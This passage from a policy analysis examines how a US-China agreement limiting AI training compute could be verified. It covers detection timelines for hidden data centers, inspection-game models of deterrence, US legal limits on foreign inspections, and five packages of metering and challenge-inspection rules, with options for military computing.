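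Other critics question the idea that one country can win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a zero-sum story, common among American policymakers, in which whoever first builds something like AGI wins. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticizes Dario Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another and start an arms race. By this logic, American preparations against a secret Chinese program could help cause one.

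The critics are persuasive about China's present behavior, but an agreement would change the incentives. A hidden site that could not compete with American data centers running at full speed might overtake them if they stopped. China's current lack of interest in the race therefore only partly indicates what it would do under a strict limit.

### The standard of effective verification

American governments have not usually insisted on catching every violation of a treaty. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators considering the INF Treaty what "effective verification" meant. If the Soviet Union broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect this in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit. The standard can be written as a condition:

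time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation brings a significant advantage

The IAEA has quantified a similar idea. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If the plutonium is separated, a state might need only days or weeks to make it into weapon parts, so inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month. If the plutonium is inside spent reactor fuel, they allow themselves three months, because the state would first have to extract it.

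How long a government takes to respond to a violation depends mostly on politics. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The radar was still years from working, so the United States had found it early enough to respond. But the Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, and until then the United States complained without leaving the treaty. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, had warned in a 1961 article that a violator who expects the other side to hesitate may not fear detection.

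### How many months of hidden training would matter

Nobody has agreed on how much hidden training would be significant, so the table uses three possible thresholds. It shows how long undeclared sites of different sizes would take to reach each one, assuming 40 percent utilization as before.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
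| 30,000 | 10 days | 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 1 day | 10 days | 3 months |

If 10²⁷ FLOP is the level that matters and China has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest number that Koopmanschap and Barten thought could not be ruled out, a training run of that size would take ten months. If the United States needs four months to respond, it has to find the site within the first six. A site with 10,000 chips would take ten times as long, so the United States could ignore it for years.

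The United States would spend most of the four months confirming the violation, deciding what to do and preparing a training run. A million H100-equivalents in American data centers could then do 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. The estimate assumes that the United States still has its chips and has been using them for permitted work. If the agreement had required it to dismantle them, it would need far longer to respond and would have to find the hidden site sooner.

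The American lead, which the Institute for Progress puts at about eight months and Lohn at about half a year, provides some extra time. If both countries froze their legal AI training now, a covert Chinese program would spend its first months catching up. But it could avoid this delay by stealing an American model. The Institute for Progress says AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stealing them would not require a large training run that satellites or power meters could detect.

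Better training methods shorten the available time. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, while Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold rate. At the tenfold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in a year, and the site with 100,000 chips would need one month to reach it instead of ten. At the threefold rate, the same reduction would take about two years. Legal developers could use the same improvements, so the hidden site would not necessarily gain a lead over them. But it would sooner reach any fixed level of danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks.

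Some of these abilities are useful immediately. Goldstein writes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which the company withheld from release in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. A state that discovers a new missile design still has to build the missile, but it could start using a list of vulnerabilities the same day.

Anthropic says the length of tasks its models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. The Institute for Progress uses a slower estimate of seven months. An eight-month head start would mean tasks about four times as long at the faster rate, or a little over twice as long at the slower one. These rates come from companies with far more chips than a hidden site would have, so a covert program probably could not match them by itself.

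That might change if AI systems took over most AI research. In the most worrying cases the Institute for Progress considers, jumps as large as Mythos could come every week or even every day. Challenge inspectors who arrived five days after the request, as the chemical treaty permits, might then be too late. Effective verification would have to establish in advance that the other side had too few hidden chips to start automating research in this way. Anthropic expects that computing power alone would then determine the pace of progress, so the number of hidden chips would matter even more.

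The evidence for such a speedup is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. For now, six months seems a reasonable target for finding a very large hidden site. The target will probably have to get shorter, so negotiators would be unwise to write it permanently into a treaty.

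### What American law allows Washington to withhold

To find an undeclared site within six months, the United States would want the right to visit Chinese military bases on suspicion, and China would want the same right in the United States. American negotiators withdrew a similar demand from the INF talks in 1987 after their own agencies considered the consequences. Congress and later presidents have protected American sites in several other agreements.

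The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the American law. A matching law in China would let Xi refuse the inspections Washington most wanted, and the United States would have little basis to object.

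The Senate also restricted what inspectors may take away. When it approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. An AI agreement with this rule would prevent Chinese inspectors from taking a suspicious chip home to scan its layers, and perhaps from taking a copy of its activity logs. They would have to use equipment in the United States and would worry that someone had tampered with it, as would American inspectors working in China.

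The Fourth Amendment protects private buildings from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. If an owner refuses a routine chemical inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant and must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation. A Chinese satellite image of a warehouse with large chillers might not be enough, and Beijing might not want to show stronger evidence to an American judge.

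The delay matters too, because a prepared violator could clear much of a 10,000-chip site overnight and a hearing the next morning might be too late. Guards could watch the exits from a public road in the meantime, but they would need legal authority to stop a truck. For declared data centers, Congress could reduce the problem by making consent to inspections a condition of an operating license. Courts already allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses such as mines and gun dealers. A license condition would not help with a building whose owner had never applied for a license.

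The government needs no warrant to let inspectors into its own property, so the warrant rule does not keep them out of an air base. At military sites, the main legal obstacle would be a presidential right of refusal like the one in the chemical weapons law.

The American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, excludes activities of direct national security significance to the United States, along with the places and information associated with them. The US government decides when the exclusion applies. Because the United States accepted the protocol voluntarily, the exclusion breaks no promise. In an AI agreement, however, the same clause would exempt from inspection the NSA's Utah data center and most other places where China would look for a covert program.

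The United States has also rejected inspections that other countries were close to accepting. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations on a protocol to enforce the ban on biological weapons, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that his government could not support the draft. The draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits, and it would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. Mahley said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to expose cheaters. The second argument was serious, because people can make dangerous germs with small amounts of ordinary laboratory equipment.

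The first argument looked different two months later, when The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefense projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The project may have been legal, but a foreign inspector who found it would have had many questions.

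The United States has, however, accepted a rival's inspectors at some of its most sensitive military sites. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, let Russian officers inspect American missile, submarine and bomber bases at short notice, and the two countries carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020. But the treaty limited each side to 18 inspections a year at listed bases, where inspectors counted a few kinds of weapon. It gave Russia no right to inspect computers at an unlisted intelligence facility.

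### Chinese inspectors in American data centers

Neither the Pentagon nor the American intelligence agencies appear to have said in 2026 whether they would admit Chinese inspectors to their computing sites. Their relationship with AI companies suggests they would resist. Goldstein reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes AI companies as central collaborators in American national security despite their public disputes with the government. Chinese inspectors at a commercial data center might therefore be near military work even if they saw no military personnel.

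In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to Goldstein. A government that worried about foreigners using a model would probably be reluctant to let Chinese officials near the servers that hold it, even if they only measured electricity and did not need to use the model.

Companies have their own reasons to object. Anthropic does not let companies use its models if they are in China or majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf. Any developer could argue that letting Chinese engineers examine its network would risk model theft. Competitors could also learn a lot from the layout of a training cluster.

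These companies accept some outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In November he wrote that the evaluators had started work. Their access is far more intrusive than a power meter, but Anthropic's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, an American organization. Amodei supports coordination with China as a later step if the parties take the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to keep export controls, and rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He does not appear to have said whether he would let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic's data centers.

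The Trump administration has shown little interest in an agreement that would need monitoring or inspections. A week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Even the warning channel for AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

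The Institute for Progress proposes preparations that would not require Washington to admit inspectors. American intelligence agencies would learn to locate large foreign computing sites and determine how they are used. The government would also fund monitoring devices and build a data center to test them, because by some estimates barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. The institute also recommends discussing verification with Beijing, and warns that an agreement reached before the devices are ready would probably depend on large-scale inspections or data center closures.

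A formal treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that the United States could detect small tests. Trump could instead sign an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but his successor could abandon it without one too, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China's leaders would have to decide whether to open their country's data centers in return for a promise that might last only until the next US presidential election.

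## Which combinations could satisfy both sides

An agreement would have to reassure each country that the other has no large hidden data center, without exposing more secrets than either could tolerate. Since each country would be both inspector and host, neither could demand access that it was unwilling to grant. The five packages compared here all meter the declared sites. They differ in what a country may do when it suspects a place that is on no list:

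- Package A, metering only. Nobody may visit an undeclared site, so the inspecting state has only its own intelligence and diplomacy.
- Package B, inspections anywhere. Each country may send inspectors into any building at short notice, as often as it likes.
- Package C, a yearly quota. Each country may demand a fixed number of challenge inspections a year, say five, under managed access.
- Package D, fence checks and a military ceiling. Inspectors may go to any suspected site but must stay outside the fence, where they measure heat and power supply. Each country also declares a maximum for its total military AI computing.
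- Package E, a ladder. The inspecting state asks for clarification, then sends inspectors to the perimeter, and as a last resort requests a visit inside by inspectors from a third country. The agreement states in advance what follows if the inspected state refuses.

Neither government appears to have proposed any of these combinations, though researchers' proposals contain most of the elements. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. But Koopmanschap and Barten classify these inspections as a way to stop cheating at monitored facilities, and they list no inspections among the ways to find hidden facilities.

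### The weakest-link rule

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. Their two goals, checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing, each break down into two tasks. A violator has to get past only one of the four, and a rational violator picks the one where detection is least likely. The system's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of detection at that task.

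If inspectors caught 95 percent of secret training runs at declared sites but only 17 percent at hidden ones, a violator would use a hidden site, and the system as a whole would catch about 17 percent of secret runs. Better meters that raised the rate at declared sites to 99 percent would not change that overall rate.

Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. First, a violator might split a training run, doing part of it within the meters' margin of error and the rest at a small hidden site. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the amount that matters overall. Second, the easiest violation to hide may also cost much more than the others. Building a hidden data center takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars, while misusing a declared one takes neither. Some violators would therefore accept the higher risk of detection at a declared site, so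 the meters there still have to be good.

The rule applies to different tasks, not to different methods for the same task. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares overlapping methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If satellites, suppliers' records and informants each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 49 percent. An agreement gains most from adding methods for its weakest task, which in all five packages is the search for hidden sites.

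### How much detection deters cheating

Inspection games are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector who cannot check everything and someone who might gain by breaking the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. The models later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

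The basic condition is short. Let complying be worth zero. A state that cheats gains G if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does, and the probability of detection is p. On average, cheating is worth:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, a detection probability above 25 percent is enough to deter cheating. If cheating would bring a lead that the other country could never overcome, G might be 100, and the inspecting state would need a probability of 77 percent. Inspections that deter a state from cheating for a modest advantage could therefore fail to deter it from cheating for a decisive one.

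L also depends on politics. A violator that expects only a 50 percent chance of any response will count half the loss, which raises the requirement in the first example from 25 to 40 percent.

False alarms raise it too, because they make honesty less attractive. Let a be the chance that a complying state suffers a false accusation and F what the accusation costs it. The condition that Avenhaus derives then becomes:

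p > (G + a × F) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a state gains 10 from an undetected violation (G) and loses 30 if it is caught (L). Inspectors then need at least a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation to deter it. If a compliant state also has a 40 percent chance of being falsely accused, and loses 5 when that happens, complying becomes less attractive and the required chance of detection rises to 30 percent.

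Avenhaus also shows that an inspector may be tempted to stop inspecting if the other side seems honest, because false alarms hurt the inspector too. If inspections stop, cheating becomes attractive again. In his model, the inspector solves this by credibly committing in advance to an inspection plan. The problem is relevant to challenge inspections, which governments have had the right to request under the chemical treaty for decades without doing so. A rule that each country must make at least one challenge a year would be a commitment of this kind, and it would also make any single request less of an insult.

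*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies a similar model to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. It gives each country an illustrative payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, and 1.0 for a return to open racing. So G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, and the formula gives a threshold of 32 percent.

That figure is the threshold for deterring cheating, not for keeping a country safe. At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the most monitoring that both countries would willingly pay for would catch 49 percent of secret advances within the first year. A government might accept such odds if it trusts its rival to weigh the risks before cheating, but probably not otherwise.

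Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, not the damage from exposed secrets. He finds that doubling this cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. Losing secrets worth as much to a country as its monitoring bill would have the same effect. This is a strong argument for choosing the least intrusive method that works.

### Chances of confirming a hidden site

The following example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose one hidden data center exists and the other country has a 30 percent chance of coming to suspect it in any given year. With no access, the inspecting state can confirm a correct suspicion 20 percent of the time. From the perimeter it can do so 50 percent of the time, and from inside 80 percent. The chance of detection over three years is:

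1 − (1 − 0.3 × chance of confirmation)³

| Access | Detection in one year | Detection in three years | Cheating does not pay if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 17% | 4.9 × G |
| Perimeter | 15% | 39% | 1.6 × G |
| Inside | 24% | 56% | 0.8 × G |

With no access, the loss would have to be about five times the gain, but with access to the inside, a loss somewhat smaller than the gain would be enough. Access can therefore partly replace severe penalties, which two nuclear powers would have trouble imposing on each other.

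The inputs are guesses, so each row below changes one assumption to show how much the result depends on it. Results are for three-year detection unless noted.

| Assumption | No access | Perimeter | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 39% | 56% |
| Suspicion arises with probability 0.1 a year | 6% | 14% | 22% |
| Suspicion arises with probability 0.6 a year | 32% | 66% | 86% |
| Half of all hidden sites never arouse suspicion, the rest do with probability 0.6 | 16% | 33% | 43% |
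| Inspectors arrive late and confirm only half of cases inside | 17% | 39% | 39% |
| Detection must come within one year | 6% | 15% | 24% |

The three columns rank in the same order under every change to the base case, except that when inspectors arrive late, inspections inside do no better than perimeter checks. It is less certain that any of the three is good enough. At a 25 percent threshold, perimeter checks pass in the base case, but even inspections inside fail if suspicion arises only one year in ten. At a 77 percent threshold, only inspections inside combined with very good intelligence pass.

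The low chance of suspicion arising is also a reason not to put all effort into inspections. If that chance is 30 percent each year, even perfect inspectors would find only 66 percent of hidden sites in three years. Perimeter checks would do equally well if better intelligence doubled the chance of suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a clause, borrowed from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, in which each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means. All five packages could include this clause as an easy way to support intelligence gathering.

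A very large site might need to be found within about six months, so three years is too long to wait. In six months, inspections inside would have a 13 percent chance of finding it at the base rate of suspicion. The true chance is probably higher, because a site with 100,000 chips should attract suspicion much sooner than a small one, but nobody can say how much higher.

### Why most challenges would find nothing

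A second illustrative calculation concerns the state that receives the inspectors. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates two errors an inspector can make: raising an alarm about someone who complied, and missing someone who did not. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews 1,000 suspicious buildings, of which 50, or 5 percent, hold a violation. Its evidence correctly points to 70 percent of the violations and wrongly points to 10 percent of the innocent buildings:

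- violations it would challenge: 50 × 0.7 = 35
- innocent buildings it would challenge: 950 × 0.1 = 95

Only 35 of the 130 challenges, or 27 percent, would find anything, even if the inspectors made no mistakes on site.

| Change | Share of challenges that find a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 1% of buildings hold a violation | 7% |
| 20% of buildings hold a violation | 64% |
| Evidence points to 95% of violations | 33% |
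| Evidence points to 20% of innocent buildings | 16% |
| Evidence points to 2% of innocent buildings | 65% |

Catching more of the real violations hardly raises the share of challenges that find one. That share passes one half only if more than about 12 percent of the buildings hold a violation, or if the evidence wrongly implicates fewer than 4 percent of the innocent ones. As long as violations are rare and intelligence is ordinary, most challenges will find no violation.

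A state that used five challenge inspections in good faith would therefore expect three or four of them to find nothing. If the agreement punished states for each inspection that found nothing, it would mostly punish them for honest requests.

A simple perimeter check can greatly reduce the number of intrusive visits. Suppose inspectors first check all 130 buildings from the perimeter, correctly clearing 80 percent of those without violations and wrongly clearing 20 percent of those with them. That leaves 47 buildings to inspect intrusively, 28 with violations and 19 without, so about 60 percent of the visits find something. But inspectors miss seven violations, which might be too many if each could produce a dangerous model.

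### The five packages compared

The percentages in the table come from the base case of the three-year example. The other entries are judgments.

| Package | Hidden sites found | Secrets exposed | Scope for abuse | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Metering only | Few (17%) | Few, all at listed sites | Small | Equal duties, unequal intelligence |
| B. Inspections anywhere | Most (56%), if hosts let inspectors in | Many | Large | Equal on paper, doubtful in practice |
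| C. Yearly quota | Up to 56%, less once the quota runs out | Some | Moderate | Equal number of visits |
| D. Fence checks and military ceiling | About 39% | Few | Small for inspectors, large for the host's military | Depends on the two ceilings |
| E. Ladder | 39% to 56%, if it moves fast | Some, at few sites | Small | Equal, if both trust the same third party |

The weakest-link rule is a problem for metering alone, because meters do nothing about hidden sites. Defenders of metering can answer that the number of hidden chips need not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, inspectors have to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would age and fail, and the state could not replace them.

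Metering also helps against a country that breaks the agreement openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. If meters report almost at once, the other side can resume racing within hours, so the defector would need to do something decisive in that time. Package A is defensible when only sites too large to hide matter, but it is a poor choice for strict limits, under which a few thousand hidden chips would be dangerous.

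Inspections anywhere would be the most effective option if both countries allowed them, but both have good reasons to refuse. Suppose the host admits inspectors to only half of the places they name, and they rely on intelligence for the rest. If the chance of confirming a correct suspicion is 80 percent with access and 20 percent with intelligence alone, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 percent. An agreement limited to perimeter inspections would give the same chance and be much less alarming to both governments.

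Supporters of package B would say that a refusal is itself evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. Before any refusal, the chance that a challenged building holds a violation is 27 percent. If a guilty host would refuse 90 percent of the time and an innocent host would refuse 60 percent of the time, to protect code-breaking or weapons work, a refusal raises that chance only to 36 percent. If an innocent host would refuse 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises it to 77 percent. Weaker inspections can therefore make a refusal stronger evidence, because an innocent state has less reason to refuse them. Preparing sites to protect unrelated secrets also gives an innocent state less reason to refuse, and the US Defense Department already trains sensitive sites to do this when arms control inspectors visit.

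Game theorists found long ago that under a quota, the violator can cheat safely once the inspector has used up its visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods while the other side counts them. With one visit in two years, G at 10, L at 30, and a visit that always finds a violation, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first year with a probability of 20 percent, and otherwise in the second. The violator can still expect a gain of 2, whether it cheats at once (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) or waits and cheats only if the visit has been used (0.2 × 10).

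Now suppose the inspector tosses a coin each year and visits if it lands heads. The inspector still averages one visit every two years, but the violator always faces a 50 percent chance of detection, twice what deterrence requires. Package C should therefore never let the number of remaining challenges visibly reach zero. For example, a country could exceed its five challenges by granting the other side an extra challenge each time. That would keep every hidden site at some risk of inspection in December and still discourage frivolous requests.

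The ladder's main weakness is delay. A violator could answer the request for clarification slowly, then argue about the perimeter and the choice of third country. The ladder would work only if someone began watching the site's exits within hours of the first request.

The stated consequence also has to be one that the other country would carry out. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating resumes development only if what it regains is worth more than the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. In his example, the gain is 1.2 and the extra cost and risk total 0.8, so the country resumes, but the margin is not wide. A threat to abandon the whole agreement over one locked building would be hard to believe, but a smaller penalty might be more credible. For example, if a state refused entry to a building suspected of holding 10,000 H100-equivalents, the other could run that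 many above its own limit until inspectors got in. This would remove much of the advantage of cheating without any vote or sanctions, but it would also mean more of the computing that both sides had agreed was dangerous.

Baker and colleagues describe several intermediate steps for the ladder. After asking for clarification, the inspecting state could sample more servers and interview more staff in the area of suspicion. With the host's cooperation, more people could look directly at declared records, starting with the host's own employees. In an extreme case, the inspecting state could demand that the host switch off some or all of its data centers during the investigation. The pause would not show whether a hidden site exists, but it would give the host a reason to settle the matter quickly. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot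 add up many small doubtful cases into one large violation.

On these scores, package E looks like the general rule most acceptable to both sides. It sends foreign inspectors inside only after less intrusive checks have failed, and the inspectors don't have to be American or Chinese. It doesn't resolve the problem of military bases, where each government would be most tempted to refuse inspection.

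### Options for military computing

Exempting the armed forces completely is the simplest option, and both militaries would like it. But it would destroy the agreement, because either state could move its best chips and engineers to a military base.

Package D tries to limit the exemption. Each country declares how much AI computing its armed forces and intelligence agencies have, and inspectors check from outside that no base draws more power than its share allows. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing a party owns is easier to verify than a rule on how it is used, because inspectors have to establish only that no large stock of chips is missing from the declaration. A military could therefore show that it was under the cap without revealing what its computers do.

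The objection is that the military exemption is a loophole. How serious it is depends on how much computing the exemption allows relative to the agreement's limit on training runs. Suppose each country may have 50 MW of military AI computing, roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, these could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The military would need about 19 months of uninterrupted computing to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only six days to reach a limit of 10²⁵. A 50 MW ceiling would therefore be tolerable only under the higher limit.

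A violator could also exceed the ceiling without any base looking unusual. Thirty bases using an extra 2 MW each would hide 60 MW, and 2 MW is easy to mistake for the power used by workshops or radar. Linking the sites would be awkward, but a military could use its own communications network. The ceiling would also have to fall as chips improved, or be set in chips instead of megawatts.

In package D's defense, some exemption will exist whatever the treaty says. Neither government is likely to open its most secret buildings, so package A in effect contains an unlimited, unwritten military exemption. A declared ceiling at least gives the other side a number to check, and a base that draws 100 MW would then be a violation rather than an unexplained power load. This argument is persuasive if the ceiling is low enough that the permitted computing would not matter much by itself. Otherwise, package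 D would legalize a military exemption large enough to matter.

Another option, which Scher and Thiergart raise, is to forbid states to put AI data centers on the same site as sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets. A military that wanted a large AI cluster would build it on a fenced plot with no aircraft, bunkers or antennas, where inspectors could count racks without learning much else. Under this rule, a large computer hall at an air base would also have no innocent explanation. However, existing machines would have to move or get an exception, and isolated military data centers would be easy to bomb.

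The agreement could also let a military keep more chips if the military split them into small groups connected by very slow links, which would rule out large training runs. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling, so this option suits separate sites better than secret bases.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. This would suit governments that want to share civilian AI and keep their weapons work private. But the same large general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and a cyber command, which makes the distinction hard to draw. A separate military ceiling avoids this problem because it limits quantity regardless of purpose.

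The ladder for ordinary buildings, with fence checks, separate sites and a low ceiling for the military, probably has the best chance of satisfying both sides. It depends on a high limit on training. If a few thousand chips were enough to exceed the limit, only inspections allowed anywhere would offer much assurance, and both governments would probably refuse those.

### Phasing in access

Several published proposals introduce access in stages, but in different orders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) starts with the least intrusive steps. An international AI agency would begin with tests of advanced models, then connect national safety institutes and agree on safeguards, and then monitor whether countries followed them. It would try out data center audits and inspections only in its fifth phase. A parallel agreement on chips would start with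 serial numbers and a registry, then add random audits and later security features inside the chips.

Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. The plan also relies on denying advanced chips to states that do not take part, which Beijing would have trouble distinguishing from existing export controls. The early steps could still be useful between rivals, because a shared registry format and a trial visit to one ordinary data center in each country would commit neither side to much.

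Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime with the opposite order, in which inspectors start with continuous physical access to the chips, and licenses built into the chips' software and other automatic checks later reduce the need for people on site. This order fits the technology better because inspectors are available now and trustworthy devices mostly are not. But it is harder politically because it requires the most access when trust is lowest.

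The most detailed timetable comes from Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, they declare their computing resources, inspectors count chips, and training is limited to audited clusters.

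Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a system in which chip factories, large buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. If one country refused an inspection, the other could very easily respond by halting its chips. But either country could also use the software in a crisis to shut down the other's hospitals and banks if these depended on the same data centers, so both militaries would insist on keeping their own chips out of the scheme.

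Gan's model suggests a drawback to starting slowly. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it catches up. In his example, the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The monitoring that both countries would pay for stops being enough to deter cheating after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to about 32 months, and a verified commitment to matching safety research extends it to about 26. These figures all depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the trend is plausible. Access would have to become faster or better as the pause went on, unless the agreement also slowed chip production.

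Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause, which would leave time to test meters and rehearse visits. The pause lasts five years, far longer than any of the periods in Gan's example. Baker and colleagues regard limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more time. They think verification cannot keep AI below a fixed level of capability forever.

The LessWrong post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* warns that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off than before, because it uses up political will and any lead over other developers while chips accumulate for a faster race afterwards. The post still considers a naive slowdown probably better than none. This is a reason not to begin a real pause with a weak package such as metering alone. The two countries could meter sites and rehearse inspections while development continued, and make the limits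 binding only once inspectors had shown that they could get into sites on time.
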